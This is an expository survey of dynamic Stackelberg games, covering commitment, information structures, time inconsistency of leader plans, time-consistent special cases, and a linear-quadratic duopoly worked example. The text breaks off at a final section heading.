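# Dynamic Stackelberg Games: Commitment over Time, the Solvable Cases, and Computation

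## Leaders, followers and what each can observe

A Stackelberg game models two decision-makers, a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes the commitment and then acts in its own best interest. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which some firms dominate others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) recount in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that he started from Cournot's model, in which two firms choose their output at the same time, and argued that a firm able to commit to a quantity does better.

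In a dynamic Stackelberg game, the players act over many periods, and their actions in one period change the circumstances in which they act later. Examples of leaders in *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems* (Zheng, Basar and Cruz, 1984) include a headquarters that announces a profit-sharing policy to its subdivisions, a utility company that uses prices to steer consumption, and a government that designs subsidies or penalties for chemical plants that pollute the water.

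### What commitment is worth

Even a small static game shows why a player would want to lead. The leader picks the row, the follower picks the column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays U, because U gives it one unit more than D in either column. The follower expects this and plays L, and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to D before the follower moves, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 2.

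A commitment here is one that the follower sees and the leader cannot take back. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that merely stating an intention to play D would achieve nothing. The leader would gain one unit by switching back to U whatever the follower did, and the follower, knowing this, would play L anyway.

The leader can do better still by committing to play U with probability $p$ and D otherwise. The follower then expects $p$ from L and $1-p$ from R, so it plays R when $p < 1/2$. The leader earns $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which is 2.49 at $p = 0.49$. The follower must know the probabilities but not see the draw. If it saw the draw, it would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would earn only $2 - p$ on average.

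At $p = 1/2$ the follower is indifferent, since both columns pay it 0.5. The leader is far from indifferent: it gets 2.5 if the follower plays R and 0.5 if the follower plays L. Most of the literature assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. An optimal commitment together with a best response chosen on that assumption is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If $x$ is the leader's mixture and $BR(x)$ the set of the follower's best responses to it, the leader's payoff is

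$$\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

The weak version replaces the inner maximum with a minimum, so ties go against the leader. In the game above, the leader can then get as close to 2.5 as it likes without reaching it, so no optimal commitment exists. In *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) say they use the favourable convention to ensure that an optimum exists.

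The tie-breaking convention usually does not affect the size of the leader's payoff. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that in generic games (all but a negligible set of payoff tables) the favourable and unfavourable readings give the leader the same value, which is at least as high as its payoff in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The convention matters more for the choice of strategy. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that for almost all payoffs the optimal commitment is unique and is either a single action to which the follower has just one best response, or a true mixture at which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader.

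The game above is fragile. Moving from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.49$ removes the tie and lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.01, but if the follower then plays L by mistake, the follower loses 0.02 and the leader loses 2. At $p = 0.4$ the leader earns 2.4 and the follower loses 0.2 by the same mistake, so a cautious leader may well prefer $p = 0.4$.

Commitment does not help the leader in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the best mixed strategy to commit to is the one the leader would play anyway. For any two-player game given as a payoff table, linear programming quickly finds the best mixed strategy to commit to.

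### Adding time

Suppose now that the game lasts for periods $k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$. A state $x_k$ summarises the physical situation at the start of period $k$: a capital stock, the level of a reservoir, the position of a vehicle. The leader takes an action $u_k$ and the follower an action $v_k$, and a law of motion carries the state forward:

$$x_{k+1} = f(k, x_k, u_k, v_k).$$

Each player adds up its payoffs over the whole game. The leader's total is

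$$J_L = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_L(k, x_k, u_k, v_k) + G_L(x_N),$$

where $G_L$ values the state left at the end, and the follower has a total $J_F$ of the same form. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral and the law of motion a differential equation, which is why control theorists speak of differential games. They also tend to write costs to minimise where economists write payoffs to maximise, a difference of sign only.

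A strategy $\gamma$ is a rule that gives the player's action in every period as a function of what that player can observe. The leader's problem is then one maximisation inside another:

$$\max_{\gamma_L}\ J_L\big(\gamma_L, T(\gamma_L)\big), \qquad T(\gamma_L) = \arg\max_{\gamma_F}\ J_F(\gamma_L, \gamma_F).$$

The follower solves the inner problem, taking $\gamma_L$ as given. The solution $T(\gamma_L)$ is the follower's best response, and the leader chooses $\gamma_L$ knowing $T$. A leader strategy that solves the outer problem, paired with the follower's best response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the dynamic game. If the follower has several best responses, the same tie-breaking convention selects among them.

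This is harder than the payoff table because the argument of $T$ is now the leader's whole strategy, whereas in the table the follower reacted to a single number, $p$. A follower who plans ahead cares about what the leader will do later. Suppose a factory can install a filter today for 10, and a government announces a pollution charge of 3 a year for the next five years. The factory would pay 15 without the filter, so it installs one. If the government instead announces that the charge will end after year three, the factory would pay only 9 and does not install the filter. The charge planned for years four and five therefore affects what the factory does today. In *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games*, Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi (2012) trace the best-known oddity of these games to this dependence. The oddity is time inconsistency, the leader's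 wish to abandon its own optimal plan once the follower has acted on it.

For the follower alone the problem is an ordinary one, and two standard tools apply to it. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last period. Write $V_k(x)$ for the most the follower can still earn from period $k$ onward when the state is $x$. If the leader's action $u_k$ depends on nothing beyond the date and the current state, then

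$$V_k(x) = \max_{v}\ \big\{\, g_F(k, x, u_k, v) + V_{k+1}\big(f(k, x, u_k, v)\big) \big\}.$$

Dynamic programming replaces one large choice with a chain of small ones. It relies on the principle of optimality, which is that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the player has reached. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, noted that the principle holds for the follower as long as the leader keeps to its announced plan, but that in general it does not hold for the leader.

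The other tool is the costate, written $\lambda_k$, which measures what a marginal increase in the state at period $k$ is worth to a player over the rest of the game. When the leader's actions do not react to a one-dimensional state, the follower's costate obeys

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\partial g_F}{\partial x_k} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\lambda_{k+1}.$$

Since this equation runs backwards from the end, today's costate already reflects everything the leader has promised to do later.

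Computer scientists mostly study the stochastic game, a version with finitely many states. In each state the players choose from a list of actions, and the pair of actions determines that round's payoffs and the probability of moving to each state next. A discount factor reduces the value of later payoffs. An example of such a game is a guard and a burglar moving between the rooms of a museum.

### What the leader's action may depend on

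The extension to dynamic games came in the early 1970s. Chen and Cruz (1972), in *Stackelburg solution for two-person games with biased information patterns*, considered a game in which one player knows only its own cost function while the other knows both, which makes the better-informed player the natural leader. They found that it can matter whether the players fix their actions at the outset or let them depend on the current state. This choice makes no difference when a single decision-maker controls a system without random shocks. In two 1973 papers, Simaan and Cruz solved games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, observed that the leader's plan can stop being optimal partway through the game, and proposed a solution concept that avoids this problem.

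In control theory, the information structure specifies what each player knows and when. It matters much more here than in ordinary optimisation, and four cases recur.

Under an open-loop commitment, the leader's action depends only on the date and the starting state, $u_k = \gamma_L(k, x_0)$. A city makes such a commitment if it publishes its bus fares for the next five years and keeps to them whether the buses run full or empty. The strategy is a list of actions that the follower can take as given when planning.

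A closed-loop memoryless commitment lets the leader's action respond to the current state: $u_k = \gamma_L(k, x_0, x_k)$. The leader still announces the whole rule at the start. For example, a water company might publish a tariff that ties each month's price to that month's reservoir level. Customers then consider that heavy use in June lowers the reservoir and so raises the price in July. This effect adds a term to the follower's costate equation that contains the derivative of the leader's rule with respect to the state. The leader must therefore choose a function whose derivative appears in the constraints, which, as Bensoussan and colleagues explain, takes the problem outside classical control theory.

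With memory, the rule may use the entire path of the state, $u_k = \gamma_L(k, x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k)$. For example, a lender's published terms might depend on the borrower's full history of balances, so two people who owe the same amount today can face different rates because one of them fell behind last year. Past states partly reveal what the follower did, so a leader with memory can sometimes detect a departure from the behaviour it wants and respond to it. However, memory also makes the problem harder to solve. Basar and Olsder (1980), in *Team-Optimal Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategies in Hierarchical Control Problems*, observed that the follower's reactions cannot be written down explicitly under closed-loop information, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

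In the feedback Stackelberg solution, the players' strategies also depend on the current state, but the leader can commit for only one period. For example, a company's board sets a division's budget each January after reading the accounts, and the division then decides how to spend it. The board moves first every year but cannot commit to later budgets in advance. In continuous time, the length of each period shrinks to zero, and the leader's only advantage is moving first at each instant.

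More information never hurts a leader who commits for the whole game. A fixed schedule is a rule that ignores the state, and a memoryless rule is one that ignores the past, so a leader with more information can still use any rule available with less. The feedback solution can be better or worse for the leader than open-loop commitment, because the leader observes more but cannot commit as far ahead. In *Closed-Loop Equilibria for Stackelberg Games*, Hernández, Hernández-Santibáñez and colleagues (2024) studied an example in which both players exert costly effort to increase the same randomly fluctuating output. Open-loop commitment and the feedback solution gave the leader the same payoff, and rules with memory gave a higher one. They do not expect the whole ranking to carry over to other games.

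Their example also depends on whether the players can see the random shocks. A leader who sees both the output and the shocks can work out the follower's effort by subtraction, and can dictate that effort if it can punish severely enough. Hernández and colleagues doubt that anyone observes the shocks in practice, since the noise is usually a modelling device, so they study rules that depend only on the path of the output.

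The meanings of "closed loop" and "feedback" vary across the literature. Cruz used them as synonyms when discussing games without a leader. For games with a leader, he proposed renaming the feedback solution the "Stackelberg equilibrium strategy" because engineers elsewhere used the two words interchangeably. The proposal did not catch on, and Lü, Ma and Wang (2026) still write "feedback Stackelberg" in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*. Zheng and colleagues reserve "closed-loop information" for a leader with memory and call any rule based on the current state a feedback strategy, regardless of how long the leader is committed to it. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025), which concerns players who decide when to stop a process, uses "closed-loop" for a leader's policy that depends on the current state and has no memory.

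The meanings of "closed-loop" and "feedback" in a Stackelberg model depend on what the leader observes and how long its commitment binds. A closed-loop commitment, with or without memory, binds the leader for the whole game, while a feedback Stackelberg solution binds it for a single period.

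## Why the leader's best plan does not stay best

A tax game with two periods shows why a leader comes to regret its own best plan. In the first period a firm, the follower, invests an amount $k$. In the second period a government, the leader, taxes the investment at a rate $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The firm earns

$$(1-\tau)k - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2$$

and the government collects $\tau k$. (Here $k$ stands for capital, and $t$ will number the periods.)

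Suppose first that the government announces $\tau$ before the firm invests and cannot change it afterwards. The firm's best response is $k = 1-\tau$, so revenue is $\tau(1-\tau)$, which is highest at $\tau = 1/2$. The firm invests 1/2 and the government collects 1/4.

If the government could reconsider after the firm has invested, it would raise the tax rate to 1 and collect 1/2, because the capital already exists and a higher tax cannot shrink it. But a firm that expects this invests nothing, so revenue is 0.

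| | Tax rate | Investment | Revenue | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a binding promise | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Government breaks its promise after the firm invests | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| Firm expects the government to set the rate late | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government wants revenue in both periods and learns nothing new between them. It changes its plan only because the firm can no longer respond. This is the simplest form of time inconsistency. A government that cannot rule out the outcome in the second row of the table gets the one in the third.

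### Where Bellman's argument breaks

Dynamic programming correctly solves the problem of a government that cannot commit to its plan, so it does not find the plan that earns 1/4. It starts from the last period, where the state is $k$ and the government collects the most, $k$, by setting $\tau = 1$. One step back, the firm expects that tax and invests nothing, so the computed value is 0.

The same thing happens in the general game. Write $W_t(x)$ for the most the leader can still earn from period $t$ onward when the state is $x$. Bellman's recursion for the leader would be

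$$W_t(x) = \max_{u}\ \big\{\, g_L(t,x,u,v) + W_{t+1}\big(f(t,x,u,v)\big) \big\},$$

where $v$ is the follower's response. That response satisfies the follower's first-order condition,

$$\frac{\partial g_F}{\partial v} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\,\lambda_{t+1} = 0,$$

where the costate $\lambda_{t+1}$ reflects the leader's later actions. So $v$ is not a function of $x$ and $u$ alone. By the time the recursion reaches period $t$, it has already chosen the leader's later actions, and it chose them without counting their effect on $v$.

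In the tax game, raising the announced rate slightly gains $k$ per unit of increase from existing investment and loses $\tau$ per unit because the firm invests less. The gain and the loss cancel at $k = \tau = 1/2$. Backward induction leaves out the loss, so it gives a rate of 1.

The state does not record what the government promised. A capital stock of 1/2 could follow either a promised rate of 1/2 or a promised rate of 0.9 that the firm ignored. Adding the promise as a second state variable makes a recursion possible again, but it does not make the leader keep the promise.

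Papavassilopoulos and Cruz (1978), in *Nonclassical Control Problems and Stackelberg Games*, explained the failure in terms of multipliers. The leader treats the follower's costate $\lambda_t$ as another state variable, with its own multiplier $\xi_t$, which measures what the leader would gain from a slightly higher $\lambda_t$. At the start, the leader can choose $\lambda_0$ freely through its announcement, so $\xi_0 = 0$ at the optimum. Later, the follower has already acted on the announcement, and $\xi_t$ is generally not zero.

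In the tax game the costate is $\lambda = 1-\tau$, the value to the firm of one more unit of capital. Before the firm invests, revenue is $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is highest at $\lambda = 1/2$. Once the firm has invested, its capital is fixed and revenue is $(1-\lambda)/2$, which has slope $-1/2$. The government would then gain by lowering $\lambda$, which means raising the tax above the rate it promised. A leader in the linear-quadratic game also departs from its old plan if it recomputes midway, because recomputing resets the multiplier to zero.

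Letting the leader's action react to the state does not remove the problem. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, studied such actions in a two-stage game with finitely many states, and Papavassilopoulos and Cruz credit them with the counterexample showing that the principle of optimality fails. Papavassilopoulos and Cruz added that in general no single rule $u(x,t)$ is best for the leader from every starting point. A lone controller normally has such a rule, so it has no reason to abandon its plan when it recomputes. Cruz described how a leader that could recompute at fixed dates might carry out only the first part of each plan before replacing it.

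### Kydland and Prescott's case against control theory

Economists know the problem mainly from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They had set out to show that optimal control theory could guide economic policy even when people have rational expectations, meaning that people forecast events, including the government's actions, as well as their information allows. They had noticed that their solutions were not the best available, but at first thought this was minor. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped change their minds.

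Their argument needs only two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the decisions of private people, and $S(x_1, x_2, \pi_1, \pi_2)$ an objective on which everyone agrees. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on $\pi_2$ as well as on $\pi_1$. A government that arrives in period two and does what is then best chooses $\pi_2$ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

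Kydland and Prescott call a policy chosen in this way consistent. The optimal policy satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

The added term is the effect of the later policy $\pi_2$ on $S$ through the earlier decision $x_1$. In the tax game, it is the loss of $\tau$ per unit. The term is zero if $x_1$ does not respond to $\pi_2$ or if changes in $x_1$ do not affect $S$. Otherwise, the consistent policy is worse than the optimal one.

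In one of their examples, society would be best off with no houses on a certain flood plain, but would want levees if the houses were already there. People who understand this build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Without a law against building, a promise not to protect the houses does not deter them. Patents raise the same problem, because once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Few people would recommend that policy, because it would plainly discourage future inventors.

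Their main example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 4 percent, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the policymaker wants to minimise a loss equal to inflation squared plus unemployment squared. If people expect zero inflation and get it, the loss is 16. The policymaker does better, though, by surprising them with inflation of 2 percent, which lowers unemployment to 2 percent and the loss to 8. People come to expect this, and expectations settle only when inflation reaches 4 percent, where the policymaker no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is then back at 4 percent and the loss is 32. A binding rule of zero inflation would have halved the loss without raising unemployment.

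Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in this example takes account of the whole future effect of its decision. The problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how its choices, once people foresee them, affect what people do now. Even partial foresight is enough to cause the problem.

From this they concluded that control theory cannot be applied to economic planning when expectations are rational. This is true of the procedure they had in mind, in which the government evaluates the current state and does what is best from there. That procedure would work if people forecast inflation mechanically from past prices, because their expectations would then be another state variable. With rational expectations, it finds the consistent policy, which is optimal only in the two special cases above.

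The claim is too strong as a statement about the mathematics of control. Papavassilopoulos and Cruz pointed out a year later that if the leader commits to a schedule of actions, its problem falls within classical control, because the follower's costate equation acts as an additional law of motion. The standard methods can therefore find the optimal plan, but they don't give the leader a reason to keep to it.

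Writers disagree about the value of a plan that the leader would like to abandon. *Stackelberg Games* (2018), a chapter in a book on industrial economics, avoids calling the open-loop outcome an "equilibrium" because players would depart from it almost at once. That objection is fair when nothing binds the leader. But a leader that has truly bound itself cannot depart from the plan, so the temptation to do so matters only because it determines how strong the commitment must be.

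### When the plan stays optimal

Sometimes the leader never wants to change its plan, most clearly when the follower already serves the leader's interests. If the government in the tax game cared about total surplus, $k - k^2/2$, it would announce a rate of zero, the firm would invest 1, and surplus would be 1/2. This is the first-best value, the most the government could get by choosing both actions itself. Once the firm has invested, changing the rate only moves money between the two, so the government has no reason to change it.

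Papavassilopoulos and Cruz argued that, in the games they studied, the principle of optimality holds if and only if the leader's problem is a team problem, one in which the follower's self-interest does not constrain the leader. They reasoned that the plan stays optimal when the leader re-optimizes at any date only if the multiplier $\xi_t$ is zero at every date, and that in this case the follower's costate equation does not bind the leader.

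Xie (1997), in *On Time Inconsistency*, found a case that does not fit. Identical households own capital $k$, produce $Ak$, and discount the future at rate $\rho$. They value consumption $c$ and a public good, both logarithmically. The government announces a path of tax rates on output and spends the revenue on the public good, with the households' own welfare as its aim. A household's costate $\lambda$ equals $1/c$, and the equations of motion are

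$$\dot k = A(1-\tau)k - c, \qquad \dot\lambda = \rho\lambda - A(1-\tau)\lambda.$$

Multiply the first equation by $\lambda$ and the second by $k$, and add them. The tax terms cancel, leaving

$$\frac{d(\lambda k)}{dt} = \rho\,\lambda k - 1.$$

The only solution that satisfies the household's condition at infinity is $\lambda k = 1/\rho$, so the household consumes $c = \rho k$ whatever taxes it expects. A higher future tax makes saving less rewarding and the household poorer, and with logarithmic utility these two effects on saving cancel. The government's best tax is then the constant $\tau = \rho/(2A)$, which remains best at every later date.

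Earlier work on the same kind of model had concluded that the plan is inconsistent by imposing $\xi_0 = 0$. Xie showed that this condition alone implies inconsistency. If the plan were consistent, $\xi_t$ would have to be zero at all times. The government's optimality conditions would then force the tax to zero, leaving no public good, which cannot be optimal. But the condition assumes that the government can choose the initial costate. Here $\lambda_0 = 1/(\rho k_0)$ is fixed by the starting capital, so the condition is not necessary and the conclusion drawn from it fails.

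Researchers had not agreed on the boundary conditions. Chamley imposed $\xi_0 = 0$ in well-known work on capital taxation, while Turnovsky and Brock did not. Xie also built a special case of Chamley's model in which the government taxes capital income at 100 percent until a certain date and not at all after that. By that date the government owns enough assets to cover its spending with the interest, so it has no reason to prolong the tax.

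Xie's tax example also shows that the "only if" in Papavassilopoulos and Cruz's statement needs a qualification. Cellini and Lambertini (2004), in *Time consistent fiscal policies in a Ramsey economy*, compared the outcome with that of a planner who chooses consumption as well as the tax. With $A = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.04$, the government and the planner both set a tax of 20 percent. Under the planner, households consume 2 percent of their capital a year and capital grows at 6 percent. When households choose for themselves, they consume 4 percent and capital grows at 4 percent. The government does not get its first-best value, but its plan stays optimal. The team condition is necessary only where the leader's announcements can move the follower's costate.

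Cellini and Lambertini also criticised the model for normalising the population to a single household. That household pays for exactly the public good it enjoys, so nobody can free-ride and the government has nothing to correct. They restored free-riding by assuming many households, and the optimal policy was still time-consistent.

Mino (2001), in *On Time Consistency in Stackelberg Differential Games*, stated the general principle behind Xie's example. The plan stays optimal if the follower's value function splits into two parts,

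$$V_F(x_t, Z_t) = \phi(x_t) + \psi(Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ stands for everything the leader will do from date $t$ on. The costate is the derivative with respect to the state, $\phi'(x_t)$, and $Z_t$ drops out. The leader's later plans may still make the follower better or worse off, but they no longer alter what it does today. The leader then faces an ordinary control problem, and its open-loop plan coincides with the feedback Stackelberg solution.

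Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Mino called the condition restrictive. Kinai, in *On the Condition for Time-consistent Open-loop Taxation*, found that results of this kind depend strongly on the utility function. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Time-Consistent Policies*, thought consistency was more common than economists believe, because the government can choose what to tax. For a wide class of utility and production functions, they could construct a tax base, such as some nonlinear function of capital, for which the best path of rates stays optimal. The tax must lower the household's lifetime utility by the same amount whatever its wealth. However, their result takes the base as fixed. A government that could revise the base might want to, so the result still assumes some commitment.

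### Repairs and what they give up

Outside these cases, a leader that cannot bind itself needs a different solution. The oldest alternative is the feedback Stackelberg solution, and Martin Herran and Rubio (2020) describe the field's move towards it as a response to time inconsistency. Under this solution, the leader loses the value of the promises it can no longer make. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recount that Simaan and Cruz found an example in which playing this way did not leave the leader better off. Cellini and Lambertini add that a government may be unable to collect or use the information it would need.

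A more recent proposal for linear-quadratic games has two tiers. On the lower tier, each player treats its later selves as separate players and looks for a plan that they will not overturn. On the upper tier, the leader and the follower play a Stackelberg game using the responses from the lower tier. The solution is weakly time-consistent, meaning that later selves keep to it as long as earlier ones have done so. If an earlier self departs from the plan, this is no longer guaranteed, whereas a strongly time-consistent plan would remain optimal from any state.

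Neither repair works in the tax game. Any plan that the second-period government would choose to keep sets a tax rate of 1 whenever the firm has invested, so the firm does not invest and revenue is 0. To earn more, the government has to change what it will want to do later.

In work that Xie reviews, Lucas and Stokey, and later Persson, Persson and Svensson, asked whether a government could choose its debts so that its successor would find it best to continue the original plan. Calvo and Obstfeld then found a technical error in the later paper, which weakened the case for this approach. In the tax game, the government gains 1/4 by breaking its promise, so a contract that makes it pay the firm slightly more than 1/4 for raising the rate would be enough to keep the rate at 1/2.

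Reputation can replace a contract if the game repeats indefinitely. Suppose the government plays the tax game every year, values next year's revenue at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, and firms never invest again after it breaks its promise. Keeping the promise is worth $\tfrac{1}{4}/(1-\delta)$, and breaking it is worth 1/2 once and nothing afterwards, so the government keeps its promise if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. A government that expects to lose office soon may have a lower $\delta$, and firms that know this will not invest.

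## Open-loop commitment and the linear-quadratic solution

An open-loop commitment gives the follower a fixed schedule to plan around, so the equations for the follower's best plan become constraints in the leader's problem. If the dynamics are linear and the payoffs quadratic, this approach leads to an explicit solution.

### The follower's conditions as constraints

Let $z_t$ be the physical state. Once the follower knows the leader's actions $u_0, u_1, \dots$, its best plan satisfies its first-order condition and its costate equation at every date. Suppose these conditions have exactly one solution and it is the follower's best response. The leader can then choose its own actions $u$, the follower's actions $v$ and the follower's costate $\lambda$ together, subject to the two conditions. The leader's problem no longer contains the follower's maximisation, but it has $\lambda$ as an extra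 variable.

*Stackelberg equilibria for discrete-time dynamic games* (Staňková and De Schutter, 2011) sets out the leader's necessary conditions for a general game with finitely many periods. The leader has one multiplier for the law of motion, one for the follower's costate equation and one for the follower's first-order condition. The multiplier on the costate equation again starts at zero. The other boundary conditions fix the state at the start and the costates at the end, so in general one has to solve for all dates at once, although linear-quadratic games allow a shortcut.

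### A duopoly with adjustment costs

QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans*, a lecture in a free online course on computational economics, works through two firms that sell the same good. The leader produces $q_{L,t}$, the follower produces $q_{F,t}$, and the price is

$$p_t = a_0 - a_1(q_{L,t} + q_{F,t}).$$

Let $u_t = q_{L,t+1} - q_{L,t}$ be the leader's change in output and $v_t = q_{F,t+1} - q_{F,t}$ the follower's. These changes cost the firms $\gamma u_t^2$ and $\gamma v_t^2$ respectively. Each firm $i \in \{L, F\}$ maximises the discounted sum of $p_t q_{i,t}$ minus its adjustment cost, with discount factor $\beta$. The leader announces its whole output path at date 0.

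The follower's first-order condition compares expanding today with expanding tomorrow:

$$2\gamma v_t = \beta\big[\,a_0 - 2a_1 q_{F,t+1} - a_1 q_{L,t+1} + 2\gamma v_{t+1}\big].$$

The left side is the cost of adding one more unit of capacity today. The right side is the revenue the unit brings next period, plus the adjustment cost the follower saves by not adding it then.

This condition links each change in output to the next one, so the follower's decision today depends on everything the leader has announced. To see how, let $\delta$ be the smaller root of

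$$\beta\delta^2 - \Big(1+\beta+\frac{\beta a_1}{\gamma}\Big)\delta + 1 = 0,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Solving the condition forward in time, and ruling out paths that explode, gives

$$q_{F,t+1} = \delta\, q_{F,t} + \delta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(\beta\delta)^j\,\frac{\beta}{2\gamma}\big(a_0 - a_1 q_{L,t+1+j}\big).$$

QuantEcon prints this rule with the signs of the last two terms reversed and, in one version, with weights that grow with distance. These errors do not affect its numerical results, because the code uses the first-order condition directly.

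The lecture sets $a_0 = 10$, $a_1 = 2$, $\beta = 0.96$ and $\gamma = 120$, and starts both firms at an output of 1. These parameters give $\delta$ of about 0.897 and $\beta\delta$ of about 0.861. If the leader announces that it will produce one more unit in every period, starting with the next, the follower's next output falls by 0.052. If the increase begins ten periods later, the follower's next output still falls by 0.012.

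### One Riccati equation

The leader could substitute this rule into its own profit, but every period's profit would then contain an infinite sum of its future outputs. A better method is to treat the follower's current change in output as a state variable. Call it $x_t$, so $x_t = v_t$. It is the follower's costate in different units, since the value to the follower of one more unit of output is $2\gamma x_t$. Rearranging the first-order condition gives $x$ a law of motion:

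$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,x_t - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\big(a_0 - a_1 q_{L,t+1} - 2a_1 q_{F,t+1}\big).$$

The physical state is $z_t = (1, q_{L,t}, q_{F,t})$, where the 1 takes care of constants. Stack $z_t$ on top of $x_t$ and call the result $y_t$. Both parts move linearly, so

$$y_{t+1} = A y_t + B u_t.$$

The leader's loss in each period, the negative of its profit, is the quadratic $y_t'Ry_t + u_t'Qu_t$, where $Q = \gamma$ and a prime denotes a transpose.

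Suppose for the moment that someone has fixed $x_0$ as well as $z_0$. The leader then faces a standard problem in control theory, and dynamic programming applies again because $y_t$ contains the one thing that the physical state left out. Guess that the leader's value is $-y'Py$ for some symmetric matrix $P$. Bellman's equation becomes

$$-y'Py = \max_u\big\{-y'Ry - u'Qu - \beta\,(Ay+Bu)'P(Ay+Bu)\big\}.$$

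The bracket is quadratic in $u$, and setting its derivative to zero gives a linear rule:

$$u_t = -Fy_t, \qquad F = \beta\,(Q+\beta B'PB)^{-1}B'PA.$$

Putting this rule back into Bellman's equation leaves a quadratic form in $y$ on both sides. They match for every $y$ if $P$ solves the Riccati equation

$$P = R + \beta A'PA - \beta^2 A'PB\,(Q+\beta B'PB)^{-1}B'PA.$$

The solution must keep discounted payoffs finite. This requirement also makes the promise credible within the model. Because $x$ tends to explode under its law of motion, the leader can keep it stable only by choosing outputs that make $x_0$ the follower's best first move.

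What remains is to choose $x_0$. History fixes $z_0$, but at date 0 the follower has not yet acted, and the leader can induce different first moves by announcing different paths. Split $P$ into blocks that match $z$ and $x$. The derivative of the leader's value with respect to $x_0$ is $-2(P_{21}z_0 + P_{22}x_0)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$x_0 = -P_{22}^{-1}P_{21}z_0.$$

With the lecture's numbers, the two rules are

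$$x_0 = 0.206 - 0.031\,q_{L,0} - 0.098\,q_{F,0},$$
$$u_t = 1.580 - 0.295\,q_{L,t} - 0.675\,q_{F,t} - 6.540\,x_t.$$

In the first period the leader raises its output by 0.110 and the follower by 0.077. In the long run the leader produces 2.5 and the follower 1.25, the same quantities as in the one-shot Stackelberg game with the same demand and no adjustment costs.

At date 0 the plan is worth 150.03 to the leader and 112.66 to the follower. QuantEcon compares this with a game in which neither firm can commit and both choose their output changes simultaneously each period, as functions of current outputs. Each firm then gets 133.33. Relative to that game, the leader gains 16.70 and the follower loses 20.67, a combined loss of 3.97.

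### What a restarted leader would change

A leader that re-optimised at date $t$ would keep the outputs it inherits, discard $x_t$, and set the follower's move to $\hat x_t = -P_{22}^{-1}P_{21}z_t$. Because its value is quadratic in $x$, it would gain exactly

$$P_{22}\,(x_t - \hat x_t)^2.$$

The gain is zero at date 0 because the plan sets $x_0 = \hat x_0$. Later the two values diverge. The figures below follow from the matrices $P$ and $F$ that QuantEcon prints.

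| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Follower's change under the plan | Follower's change after a restart | Leader's gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.0766 | 0.0766 | 0 |
| Date 10 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 3.70 | 0.0114 | 0.0142 | 0.20 |
| Long run | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.88 |

The long-run gain is small compared with the 156.25 that the leader's remaining plan is worth, but it persists. The restarted leader wants to produce less than it promised, which lets the follower expand a little. Planning high output for date 10 helped the leader limit the follower's expansion at dates 0 to 9, but by date 10 those dates have passed and keeping to the plan no longer brings that benefit.

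The plan therefore depends on history. For example, when the leader produces 1.75 and the follower 1.40, the leader raises its output by 0.046 if the firms reached these outputs after ten periods of the plan, but by only 0.027 if the game starts there. The physical state is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from $x_t$. Since $x$ has its own law of motion, one can eliminate it and write the leader's action as a function of all the physical states since date 0.

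Such a formula looks like a closed-loop rule that reacts to the follower's output, but it must not work as one, or the first-order condition above would be wrong. QuantEcon avoids this by computing the leader's path from the follower's planned output $\tilde q_F$ and planned change $\tilde x$, which the follower cannot affect. The follower's own rule is then

$$x_t = \tilde x_t + 0.103\,(\tilde q_{F,t} - q_{F,t}).$$

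If the follower produces less than planned, it closes about a tenth of the gap each period, and the leader's output stays on schedule. A follower that starts at the planned output sets $x_t = \tilde x_t$ and has no reason to change its plan later.

### Which conditions the formula needs

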